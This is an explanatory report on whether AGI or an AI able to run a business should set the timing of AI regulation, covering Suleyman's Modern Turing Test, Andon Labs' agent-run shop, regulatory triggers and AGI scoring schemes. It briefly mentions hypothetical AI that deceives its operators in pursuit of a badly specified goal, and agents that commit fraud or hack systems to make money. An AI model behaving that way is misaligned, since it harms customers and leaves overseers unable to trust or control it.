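# Artificial General Intelligence and AI That Can Run a Business as Milestones for Timing Regulation

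## Two milestones and the problem of when to regulate

Governments that plan to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to do it as well as how. One common proposal is to apply stronger rules once AI systems reach a certain level of ability. The best-known candidate for that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable tasks. Others propose a more concrete milestone, an AI system that can run a business with little human help. They expect such a system to arrive before AGI and to matter to the economy as soon as it does.

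AGI is the harder of the two to picture, because no single task defines it. Suppose an accounting firm uses a system to prepare tax returns, then a hospital uses the same system to plan nurses' shifts and a publisher uses it to edit textbooks, all without anyone rebuilding it. When the work is unfamiliar, the system learns as a capable new employee would, and it soon does the job at least as well as the people around it. The researchers who spread the term in the early 2000s had this range in mind. According to Kahn in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), they wanted a name that distinguished their ambition from the machine learning programs of the day, each of which could do only one narrow task.

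A shop in San Francisco already roughly approximates the business milestone. Andon Labs, a company that sets AI agents to run real businesses, has put an agent named Luna in charge of the shop, Andon Market. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending email, spending money or running code.) According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna, not a human, makes the decisions about stock and staffing.

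Fortune (2026) reports that each of Andon Labs' businesses has a lead agent instead of a chief executive, with sub-agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. People still do the physical work, and Andon Labs legally employs the shop's two full-time staff. A system that had fully reached the milestone would find a product people want, buy the stock, set prices, hire and keep the accounts, month after month, with only occasional human help. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman named such systems artificial capable intelligence (ACI) and placed them between today's AI and AGI.

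### The definition in OpenAI's charter

People who argue about AGI often mean different things by it, and the differences can move its expected date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, though the two questions sound nearly identical to a lay reader.

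The usual reference point for AGI is the charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a person at every step. "Outperform" requires more than matching people. "Economically valuable work" ties the definition to the labour market, and Kahn dates the shift from cognitive to financial measures of AGI to this charter. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI did not specify which tasks qualify or how many of them make up "most", so two people could accept the definition, look at the same system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

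The charter's definition of AGI has nonetheless lasted. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity without defining the term again. But when the company suggested in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, still quoted the charter's wording as the goal.

OpenAI also wrote in its charter that it believed AI would have "broad societal impact before AGI". If that is right, a government that waits for AGI before regulating will act only after the first large effects, so it has a reason to look for an earlier marker.

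### Is running a business the narrower task?

People usually call the business milestone narrower than AGI because most definitions of AGI refer to a vast range of human cognitive skills, and as Kahn points out, a successful business might not need all of them. A shopkeeper, for example, does not have to prove theorems or translate poetry.

Yet some people have used almost the same task to define AGI. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how long it would take before AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which Fridman offered as a test of AGI. Huang answered that AGI had already arrived, then added that Fridman had not asked for the company to stay that valuable "forever". Later in the conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. By Huang's account,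 then, whether AI could pass the test depended on the kind of business it had to build.

The amount of human help matters as much as the size of the firm. When Fortune (2026) asked whether GPT-6 Astra could build a billion-dollar company, the stock analyst Gil Luria called the idea hypothetical until a single founder using an AI model, or an AI agent with no founder, has built one. These are very different achievements, because a founder may supply the judgement and leave the labour to the AI, while an agent with no founder has to supply both.

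Running a business may also not be much "narrower" than general intelligence, because it takes many skills at once. A manager has to negotiate with suppliers, read customers' moods, remember what went wrong last spring and plan for the next one. Kahn describes a framework that researchers at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, which divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Under this framework, the AI models of that time were ahead of most people in mathematics and factual recall but behind average people in learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. A shopkeeper uses those weaker faculties every day. If they are the last to improve, AI may not be able to run a business much before it reaches AGI.

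AI systems differ in intelligence and autonomy as well as breadth, and part of the confusion comes from considering only breadth. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates generality from the level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Running a small shop takes moderate skill at a fair number of tasks, along with the autonomy to work for months without anyone else deciding what to do next. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system could excel across many cognitive domains, and so count as AGI on an economic definition, yet be unable to pursue goals on its own. Such a system might do excellent work for any manager but be poor at managing. The charter's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous" excludes some of these systems, though other definitions do not. The business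 milestone seems narrower in subject matter than AGI, but it is much less certain that it will come first, as it must if it is to serve as an early warning.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A milestone is a proposal about when to regulate, and choosing when to regulate a new technology has long been difficult. In 1980 David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* that regulators can change a technology's course early on, but know too little about its harms at that stage to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

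Chesterman (2023), in *When to Regulate AI*, uses the motor car to illustrate the problem of when to regulate. In 1906, a British Royal Commission studied the risks posed by cars, and the chief danger seemed to be the dust they threw up from the road. Transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and governments that try to cut them face economic and political resistance at every step. Nobody in 1906, however careful, could have learned about this larger harm by inspecting the few cars then on the road.

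*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why both halves of the dilemma tend to hold. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after firms have sold it widely in products and people have had time to arrange their lives around them. As the technology spreads, groups with an interest in keeping it going also form, and they obstruct control. A regulator who waits to learn the effects will therefore also face this resistance.

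The pattern also applies fairly well to AI-run businesses. Regulators can learn little from one shop in San Francisco about what would happen if thousands of firms with AI managers competed with one another, borrowed money and hired staff. Once thousands exist, their owners, lenders and employees will have reasons to oppose a rule that would shut the firms down.

Acting early can also do harm. Chesterman recalls that when the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, American researchers in the field fell behind those in other countries. Acting late runs into what scholars of regulation call the pacing problem, the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents this problem as compounding the dilemma. Collingridge advised spending less effort on predicting harms and more on keeping decisions flexible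 or reversible, so that a society could correct its mistakes once it understood them. Chesterman concedes that this is hard too, since some decisions come too late to prevent the harm.

The time between "too early" and "too late" to regulate a technology depends on how fast it spreads. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect the economy or national security. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Historical gaps may be a poor guide for software that people can use in a web browser the day it is released.

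They advise matching the timing of regulation to the harm. Safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do damage before many people have access to it. Labour and education policy can wait for visible changes in the economy. On this reasoning, no single milestone could serve every purpose. A sign that AI has begun to run firms might come in time for a labour ministry but far too late for an agency concerned with biological weapons.

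### Milestones, thresholds and triggers

Three terms are easy to confuse in discussions of when to regulate AI. A milestone is a described point in AI capability that people watch for, whether or not any law refers to it. A threshold is a defined level on some measure, above which extra duties or precautions apply. A trigger is the fact that brings a legal duty or a company's commitment into force.

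"AI can run a business" is a milestone. To turn it into a threshold, somebody would have to choose a measure and a level, such as an agent managing a firm with $1 million in annual sales for six months with no more than an hour of human help a week. A legislature could then make crossing that threshold the trigger for a duty, such as registering the agent or insuring against the losses it causes. Many milestones never become triggers for legal duties. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. This is a useful signal, but it would place no obligation on anyone.

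A trigger can also lack a usable measure. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical "triggering condition". Judging whether that condition is met requires a forecast, and experts looking at the same evidence make very different forecasts about AGI.

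The triggers that laws and company policies use are of four kinds:

- Training compute: a duty applies when a developer trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).
- Company size: a duty applies to developers whose revenue or spending exceeds a set amount, whatever their models can do.
- Tested capability: a duty applies when tests show that a model can do a specific thing, such as help someone make a biological weapon.
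- Role: a duty applies when someone gives an AI a particular job, such as screening job applicants or managing a company.

These differ in how easily an official can check them and in how closely they track harm. Compute is comparatively easy to observe, but Sarma and colleagues call it crude because the same amount can yield models of different ability, and developers can train to just below the line. Company size is also easy to check, since accounts can be audited, but it reveals little about a model. Tests of capability track harm more closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that require stronger precautions when a model reaches a specific dangerous capability, rather than general intelligence. The governance scholar Matthijs Maas also prefers to focus on capabilities. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of Maas's book, bans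 on AI techniques fare badly because the techniques have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond neatly to harms.

The business milestone could trigger regulation in two of these forms. A law based on tested capability would impose duties once a model had shown that it could run a firm, perhaps before anyone had let it do so. A law based on role would impose them only when an owner put an AI in charge, so a capable model that nobody used in this way would create no duties. The capability version gives earlier notice but depends on a convincing test. The role version requires an official only to find out who is managing the company, but its duties begin only once an AI is already running it.

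### Five views

Suleyman and others who watch for AI that can run a business want a marker that governments can recognise in the economy before AGI arrives. Researchers who favour measuring general capability would track how AI performs across the full range of human cognitive skills, including those that commerce doesn't require. Supporters of thresholds on dangerous capabilities don't focus on generality, because a model might help an attacker build a weapon or break into a computer network long before it could do most people's jobs. Critics of regulating by milestones doubt that any level of capability marks the right moment to act, and pay more attention to how people use AI. A proposal in Delaware concerns the legal rules for companies that AI agents manage.

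These views differ partly on facts, starting with how well AI runs businesses now. They also differ on who could credibly declare that a milestone has been reached, and on which of the four kinds of trigger a law should use. The remaining dispute is about staged thresholds, where each level brings stronger duties than the last. These are useful only if they leave enough lead time, which is the time between a trigger applying and the harm or change that regulators want to act before.

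## The case for watching for AI that can run a business

In the summer of 2023, most public argument about AI concerned either existing chatbots or a far more powerful AGI that might arrive at some unknown date. Suleyman thought this left out the stage that would matter soonest, when AI could carry out practical projects with little supervision. He argued that AI would reach this stage long before it matched people at everything, and that the economy would start to change at that point.

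Suleyman called this stage artificial capable intelligence (ACI). *The Coming Wave*, the book he and the writer Michael Bhaskar published that September, describes it as "still a long way from being fully general". The book's fuller definition, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence*, is "the point at which AI can achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight". A system counts as ACI because of what it gets done, whether or not it is conscious.

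The gap between ACI and AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Suleyman and Bhaskar reserve the term for AI that performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people. OpenAI's charter uses a less demanding definition. By that definition, an AI that could do most of what companies pay people to do would already be close to AGI, so the gap would be small.

Suleyman expected ACI to change the economy first because most of the world's economic output, he wrote, passes in some way through screens that an AI could use. A company could connect such an AI to its records and let it sell, hire, plan and lobby, while a small team of human managers checked the results. He thought people would start to feel the risks of job losses at this point, when AI stopped being a useful extra and became "the center of the world economy".

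This argument generalizes quickly from one kind of business to all of them. Online retail suits an AI unusually well, because factories and couriers do the physical work and the seller can carry out nearly every decision through a web page or an email. A care home or a building firm could hand over much less of its work to an AI. Success in online retail would therefore be good evidence that AI can do office work, but weaker evidence of what it can do in the rest of the economy.

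### The Modern Turing Test

Suleyman proposed a new test for the arrival of ACI, as a successor to the one the mathematician Alan Turing devised in 1950. In Turing's test, judges hold a typed conversation and guess whether a person or a machine is answering. By 2023 language models had passed this test or come close, but this revealed little about what they could do in the world. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that AI had passed Turing's test "without any fanfare".

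In the Modern Turing Test, a person gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Suleyman described how this might go in an interview with the radio programme Marketplace (Jamali, 2023, *It's imperative*). The AI searches online for what shoppers like and dislike, then invents a product. It finds a manufacturer, perhaps in China, and negotiates the design and the price. It arranges for the supplier to ship orders straight to customers, lists the product on Amazon or a similar site, and writes the advertising. If the first version sells badly, it presumably has to work out why and try something else before the money runs out.

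Suleyman still expected a person to approve the work at various points, open a bank account and sign the contracts. He did not limit the number of approvals or say what they could include. If the person rejects the AI's first three product ideas and approves a fourth that sells, they may have made the decision on which the whole business depended, even though their only role in choosing the product was to approve or reject the AI's proposals.

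In an early experiment in March 2023, the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a budget of $100 and the role of an "entrepreneurial AI" named HustleGPT. According to Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*, Fall followed the model's instructions to buy a cheap web address and set up a site about eco-friendly products, with links to shops that would pay a commission. Suleyman wanted to rule out this kind of human help, so an AI would have to do the work itself to pass his test.

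In 2023 Suleyman thought AI developers still had several problems to solve before a system could run a business. The system would need hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones that all serve it. It would also need a reliable memory and accurate, current information about things like components and shipping.

Suleyman told Jamali that the goal was "not necessarily to make money" and that the dollar was a unit for measuring progress. A bank balance has an advantage over a panel of judges, who may be easy to fool. But "make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. A seller who buys $95,000 of stock, sells it for $100,000 and does this ten times has made $1 million in sales but only $50,000 in profit before other costs.

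### From a warning to a pause

Suleyman wrote that there should be "a conversation—and, likely, a pause" before anyone deploys an AI that passes his test. His reason was that the abilities that let an AI build a business could also help to win an election, run infrastructure, seize enemy territory or break into a rival's computer systems.

He also worried about how many people would have these abilities. In a summary of *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman point out that steam-powered factories, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants took so much money and effort to build that only governments and a rich few could have them. They expected ACI to be cheap enough for almost anyone. On this view, even a regulator with no interest in online shops has a reason to watch them, because a much more general ability to get things done would first be easy to see in commerce.

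It is uncertain how far an AI's ability to run a business would carry over to military strategy. A shop gets quick feedback from its sales, its suppliers want the deal to succeed, and a bad product loses only money. A general faces an enemy who hides information and tries to make the plan fail. Suleyman himself argued in *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a podcast interview, that science would be harder for AI than business, partly because businesses produce plentiful records of how people do each task. Armed conflict produces far fewer such records than retail does, so an AI that had made $1 million online might still be a poor military strategist.

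Suleyman also did not propose that reaching the milestone should trigger regulation. His broader aim was "containment", by which he and Bhaskar mean the ability to monitor, restrict and if necessary shut down a technology. Their summary lists ten layers of measures, including audits, government licences, international treaties and using supply-chain choke points to give regulators more time. None of these layers begins when an AI passes the test. In a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) add that Suleyman wanted to slow AI development, perhaps through export controls.

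*Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Coming Wave*, criticizes the book as vague about the rules that would matter most. Suleyman advises against AI that improves itself or acts autonomously, but according to the review he spends only one sentence on this and says little about which rules a government could enforce. The Modern Turing Test therefore serves as a warning to the public but creates no legal duty.

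A pass would also come too late to trigger the pause Suleyman wanted. He wanted it to start before anyone put such a system into use, but an AI can pass the test only by spending real money and dealing with real suppliers and customers. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* raises a related worry that any money-making test gives an AI enough freedom to commit fraud or hack into computers. To pause in time, a government would have to act on earlier signs, such as agents that could already do each step well under supervision, or that did well in a simulated market.

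### The forecasts since 2023

Suleyman has given several dates for the milestone. In June 2023, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, he expected AI to reach it within two years. In July he wrote that something like it "could be as little as two years away". In his book, as quoted in *Book review*, he thought an AI would probably do it with a few minor human interventions within a year, and with none in three to five years.

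Mok (2024), in *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor*, reports that he gave a longer forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2024. He was "pretty sure" that the abilities would exist and be cheap and widely available within five years. Near the end of 2025, in *Moonshots EP 216*, he again put the date about two years away.

The earliest of these dates passed without a success that Suleyman recognised, since in January 2026 he was still calling ACI the next big milestone to watch for. The book's forecast of a fully autonomous pass between 2026 and 2028 could still prove right. This record doesn't show that the milestone is far off, but a government that planned around the two-year forecast would have expected the change in 2025, while one that used the Davos forecast might have planned for 2029.

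The January 2026 version also changed the test. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes Suleyman's post on X: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported the same wording on 6 January. The agent has to end up with $900,000 more than it started with, so high sales alone are no longer enough. Suleyman doesn't mention a retail website, a deadline or what help a human may give, though he may have left these out only to keep the post short.

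The test's deadline of a few months stops a program with no business ability from passing through ordinary investment returns. Hackaday, a website for hardware enthusiasts, joked that a spreadsheet script could pass by picking mutual funds if it had long enough. At a return of 7% a year, $100,000 would take about 34 years to become $1 million.

The word "legally" closes a different loophole. An agent scored only on its bank balance could sell counterfeit goods, post fake reviews or take payment for products it never ships. The new condition rules these out, but it makes the test somewhat less simple because somebody now has to examine how the agent made its money. The condition also suits a test of business skill better than it suits a warning. An AI that made $1 million by fraud would fail the 2026 version, but a regulator would have at least as much reason to worry about it as about one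 that made the money legally.

Suleyman has brought forward his forecast for more general AI. He now expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*. If agents pass the business test in 2027, as Suleyman suggested in late 2025, the two milestones might be only a year or so apart. A government could do little with so short a warning. The order of the milestones is also uncertain. OpenAI's five-level scale of AI progress puts AI that can do the work of a whole organisation last, after AI that can invent things.

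### How much one success would show

Suppose a company announces that its agent has turned $100,000 into $1 million by selling a novelty lamp. The agent may be good at business, or the lamp may have sold well because it happened to appear in a popular video. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) discussed Suleyman's proposal, and a reader named Seth wondered how many failed products the test would allow before and after a single hit. He gave fashion and joke gifts as examples of markets where almost everything fails but a rare success can make a fortune.

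The number of attempts can change the meaning of a success completely. Imagine that 1,000 people each give an agent $100,000, and that these agents have no business skill at all. Each has a 0.5% chance of reaching $1 million because its product happens to catch on. On average, five will pass:

1,000 × 0.005 = 5

Each attempt has a 99.5% chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

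1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

So there is about a 99% chance that at least one owner will be able to announce a success, even though none of the agents is any good. This can mislead people even if nobody lies, because the lucky owners have a story to give the newspapers, while the others have good reason to keep quiet about the money they lost.

Suppose a skilled agent, unlike these, passes one time in five. If an owner announces a single attempt in advance, a pass is 40 times as likely from the skilled agent as from an unskilled one. But if the public hears only that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded, that result was almost certain whether or not the agents were skilled, so it is almost no evidence of skill. The strength of a reported success as evidence therefore depends on how many failures went unreported.

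In practice the attempts would not be fully independent. Many agents might run on the same model, choose the same lamp and succeed or fail together. The average would still be five passes in 1,000, but the passes would tend to cluster, so the chance of seeing none would be higher than calculated.

Even without luck, some of the profit may not be due to the agent's ability. A famous AI company can get better terms from suppliers than an unknown seller can, and shoppers may buy a product simply because an AI designed it. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* describes a precedent from 1984, when a program called Racter became the author of a published book. The book was made up of odd, rambling passages, and a publisher would probably not have accepted it from a human. Novelty like this can produce a false positive in a test that counts the first time an AI does something.

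Another difficulty is that the market reacts to the agents. The same essay predicts that rivals will compete away the profit from most market gaps as soon as AI can exploit them. An early agent could therefore pass, while a better one fails two years later because it has a thousand equally good competitors.

The test can also miss the change it is meant to reveal. Suppose a batch of stock takes six weeks to make, ship and sell. In 24 weeks an agent has time for four batches, and to multiply its money by ten it has to make a profit of about 78% on each one and reinvest everything. Most competent shopkeepers would fail, and so would an agent that could keep an ordinary shop modestly profitable for years. Yet thousands of such agents could put a great many managers out of work, and a regulator who relied on the $1 million figure might see no warning of it.

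### Testing for reliability

Another Language Log reader, Kenny Easwaran, gave what may be the best defence of Suleyman's idea. Easwaran replied that the test was meant to find out whether a system could make a big difference in the world by itself, and was never a reasonable measure of human-level intelligence. Anything that could "reliably" turn $100,000 into $1 million, Easwaran argued, would soon gain great wealth and power. An agent that multiplied $100,000 by ten every six months would have $100 million after a year and a half, unless it ran out of customers first.

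Requiring an AI to succeed "reliably" answers much of the objection about luck, but only if somebody measures reliability. An evaluator could register 20 attempts in advance and publish every result. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, three or more would pass by luck in only about one in 7,500 such experiments. The attempts would cost at most $2 million in starting capital, a small sum for a large AI company.

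The 0.5% in the example is invented, so the evaluator would also have to find out how often luck produces a pass. Human comparison groups would help. Experienced sellers and beginners could receive the same money, deadline and tools as the agents, and trade in the same months. If a craze for home exercise raised all sellers' profits, the humans' results would show it. Some of the human sellers should also have an AI assistant. The milestone concerns an agent that can manage without a person, and comparing agents only with unaided humans would not show what the person adds.

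Profit should be only part of the result. The evaluator could also record how many attempts lost everything, whether the agents kept accounts and obeyed the law, and how many minutes of human help each one needed. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends measuring success rates over a random sample of real tasks rather than waiting for a first success, partly because a rate can show gradual progress. If an agent kept 2 of 20 shops solvent one year and 11 of 20 the next, a government would have evidence to act on well before anyone made $1 million. Make Me a Million-Bench and other trials have begun to measure how well agents make money.

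Language Log's post objected that success at developing products is a poor measure of general capability, and that people in other fields might prefer to see an AI manage a lawsuit, run and publish a psychology experiment or oversee the rebuilding of a house. Suleyman can accept this fairly easily, because he was looking for a sign of economic change, not a complete account of intelligence. But his claims about elections and armed conflict depend on the ability being general, and success at a varied set of projects would be better evidence for those claims than success at running 20 shops.

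Repeated trials also take time. If each lasts six months, 20 in a row would take ten years, and developers would have replaced the model many times by then. Running them all at once would take only six months, but the agents might compete for the same customers. An evaluator could reduce this problem by giving the agents different products and regions, and a more modest goal, such as keeping a small business solvent without help. An agent would probably reach that goal sooner than it reached $1 million, so the milestone would give earlier warning.

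## The case for measuring general capability

A government could learn a good deal about how a model runs a shop from 20 well-run trials of AI shopkeepers, but much less about what the same model could do in a pharmacy, a law firm or an army. People who prefer to measure general capability start from this limitation. People can use a general system in almost any field without rebuilding it, so a regulator who lists its risks by use will always have an incomplete list.

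A medical regulator can work out most of the ways a program that only reads X-rays might go wrong. Nobody can do this for a model that also drafts contracts, writes software and learns new trades from manuals. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that it is impossible to list every task a sufficiently general system could do. They treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, because developers cannot prepare a system for every use in advance. A regulator's list of risks would also go out of date if a system learned a skill that brought new risks after it had been inspected.

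Measuring general capability could also give earlier notice. Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A developer can run cognitive tests before releasing a model, while Suleyman's test gives a result only once the agent is trading.

But breadth alone does not change a society. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a general technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt further inventions. A regulator who measured only breadth would learn what AI might do, but could not tell how soon it would affect people.

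### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues took as their precedent the standard levels of driving automation, which gave policymakers a shared vocabulary for self-driving cars. They rate an AI system on two dimensions. Performance is how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing only against people fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Above a level for software without AI, performance has five levels:

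- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at or above the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of September 2023 counted as "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did most other things less well. A general system's level depends on how well it does most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few. An AGI does not need a body or any physical skill.

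This scheme has no category between narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it for treating generality as one or the other, and proposed five degrees based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. A shopkeeping agent, for example, fits neither category well, since it does far more than a chess program and far less than a general worker.

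Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability. Their scale runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Better systems make more autonomy practical, but their owners do not have to grant it. A shop owner could give a model control of the bank account or only ask it for advice on prices, and the same model would be running the business only in the first case. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also separates the two, showing how a developer can vary an agent's autonomy without changing its model or tools. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that DeepMind's autonomy levels describe only what people permit, and would not show whether a system would start projects nobody had asked for if it were allowed to.

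The two ratings imply different levels of capability for AI that runs a business. Morris and colleagues place Suleyman's ACI at Competent AGI, the level they think best matches many existing definitions of AGI. But they expected fully autonomous agents to become practical only with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, and an agent that runs a firm with little help is close to fully autonomous. Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a shop without waiting for either. This one experiment shows that owners may grant autonomy earlier than the scale suggests is wise. It does not refute the prediction, which was about when such agents would work well enough for people to adopt them.

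The scheme also links levels to risks. Below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expect harm to come mostly from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI, they expect job losses across many industries. They think extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, become most likely at Virtuoso AGI and above. If they are right, and ACI does belong at Competent AGI, it would arrive one level before the worst job losses, much as Suleyman hopes.

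The scheme has no test. Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or set a pass mark, though they guessed that a system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks but not all. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding tasks to. A tester can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot, but showing that it has reached the level is much harder. An official who needs a date on which legal duties begin would have trouble getting one from the scheme.

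### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale with five levels along a single dimension. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a company document: Chatbots hold conversations, Reasoners solve problems as well as people, Agents take actions, Innovators help with invention, and Organizations "can do the work of an organization". According to PYMNTS, a Reasoner would match a person with a doctorate, and an Agent could act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI put itself at the first level and thought it was approaching the second.

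The levels are different kinds of achievement, and AI may not reach them in order. An agent could run a small shop, which is the work of an organization, without inventing anything. The top level also doesn't specify the size of the organization. A corner shop and an airline are both organizations, but no single person could do all the work of an airline, so an AI that did would be well beyond human level.

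Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the scale doesn't show where AGI falls. By the charter's definition, AGI could arguably be anything from a very good Agent to an Organization. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders could change the levels after hearing from employees, investors and the board. A law could hardly rely on a scale that the regulated company was free to rewrite, though that freedom is reasonable for an internal progress chart.

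OpenAI has since proposed a different general measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Since people write about nearly everything, perplexity covers a wide range of knowledge without requiring a list of tasks. But it would not show a regulator which skills a model had gained.

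### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the test that DeepMind's levels lack. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results.

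The score covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. Each domain divides into narrower abilities with points of their own. In long-term memory storage, for example, a model can earn 4 points for linking new pieces of information, such as a face and a name it learned yesterday. It can earn 3 for recalling the gist of a story and 3 for repeating something exactly, such as an address. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks without tying the score to a fixed set of questions, so developers cannot simply train on the answers, although two graders may disagree. Their scores for two OpenAI models were:

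- General knowledge: 8 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-5.
- Reading and writing: 6 and 10.
- Mathematics: 4 and 10.
- Reasoning about new problems: 0 and 7.
- Working memory: 2 and 4.
- Storing long-term memories: 0 and 0.
- Retrieving long-term memories: 4 and 4.
- Visual processing: 0 and 4.
- Auditory processing: 0 and 6.
- Speed: 3 and 3.

GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 in total and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57. Much stronger models have replaced both, so the scores are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to AI today.

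Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This objection is weaker against Suleyman's test, in which the AI has to make the business decisions itself.

The zero score for memory storage matters for running a business because a shopkeeper has to remember what happened on earlier days. An agent can work around this by keeping notes in a file and rereading them each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that using a very long working memory in place of lasting storage fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. AI-run shops test this fairly directly. If an agent with a good filing system can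 keep a shop going for a year, then the lack of memory storage is less disabling than the zero score suggests.

### What an average hides

A system that scores 60% in all ten domains has the same average as one that scores 100% in six and zero in the other four, though the second might be unable to see, hear or remember. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

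Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total instead. The ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so Fourati replaces it with a family of averages, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even further. Fourati takes the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%. GPT-5's score, which Fourati gives as 58% on the ordinary average, drops to 24%.

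These figures depend partly on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise it to about 39%, even though no memory test could reliably distinguish a score of 1% from a score of almost nothing.

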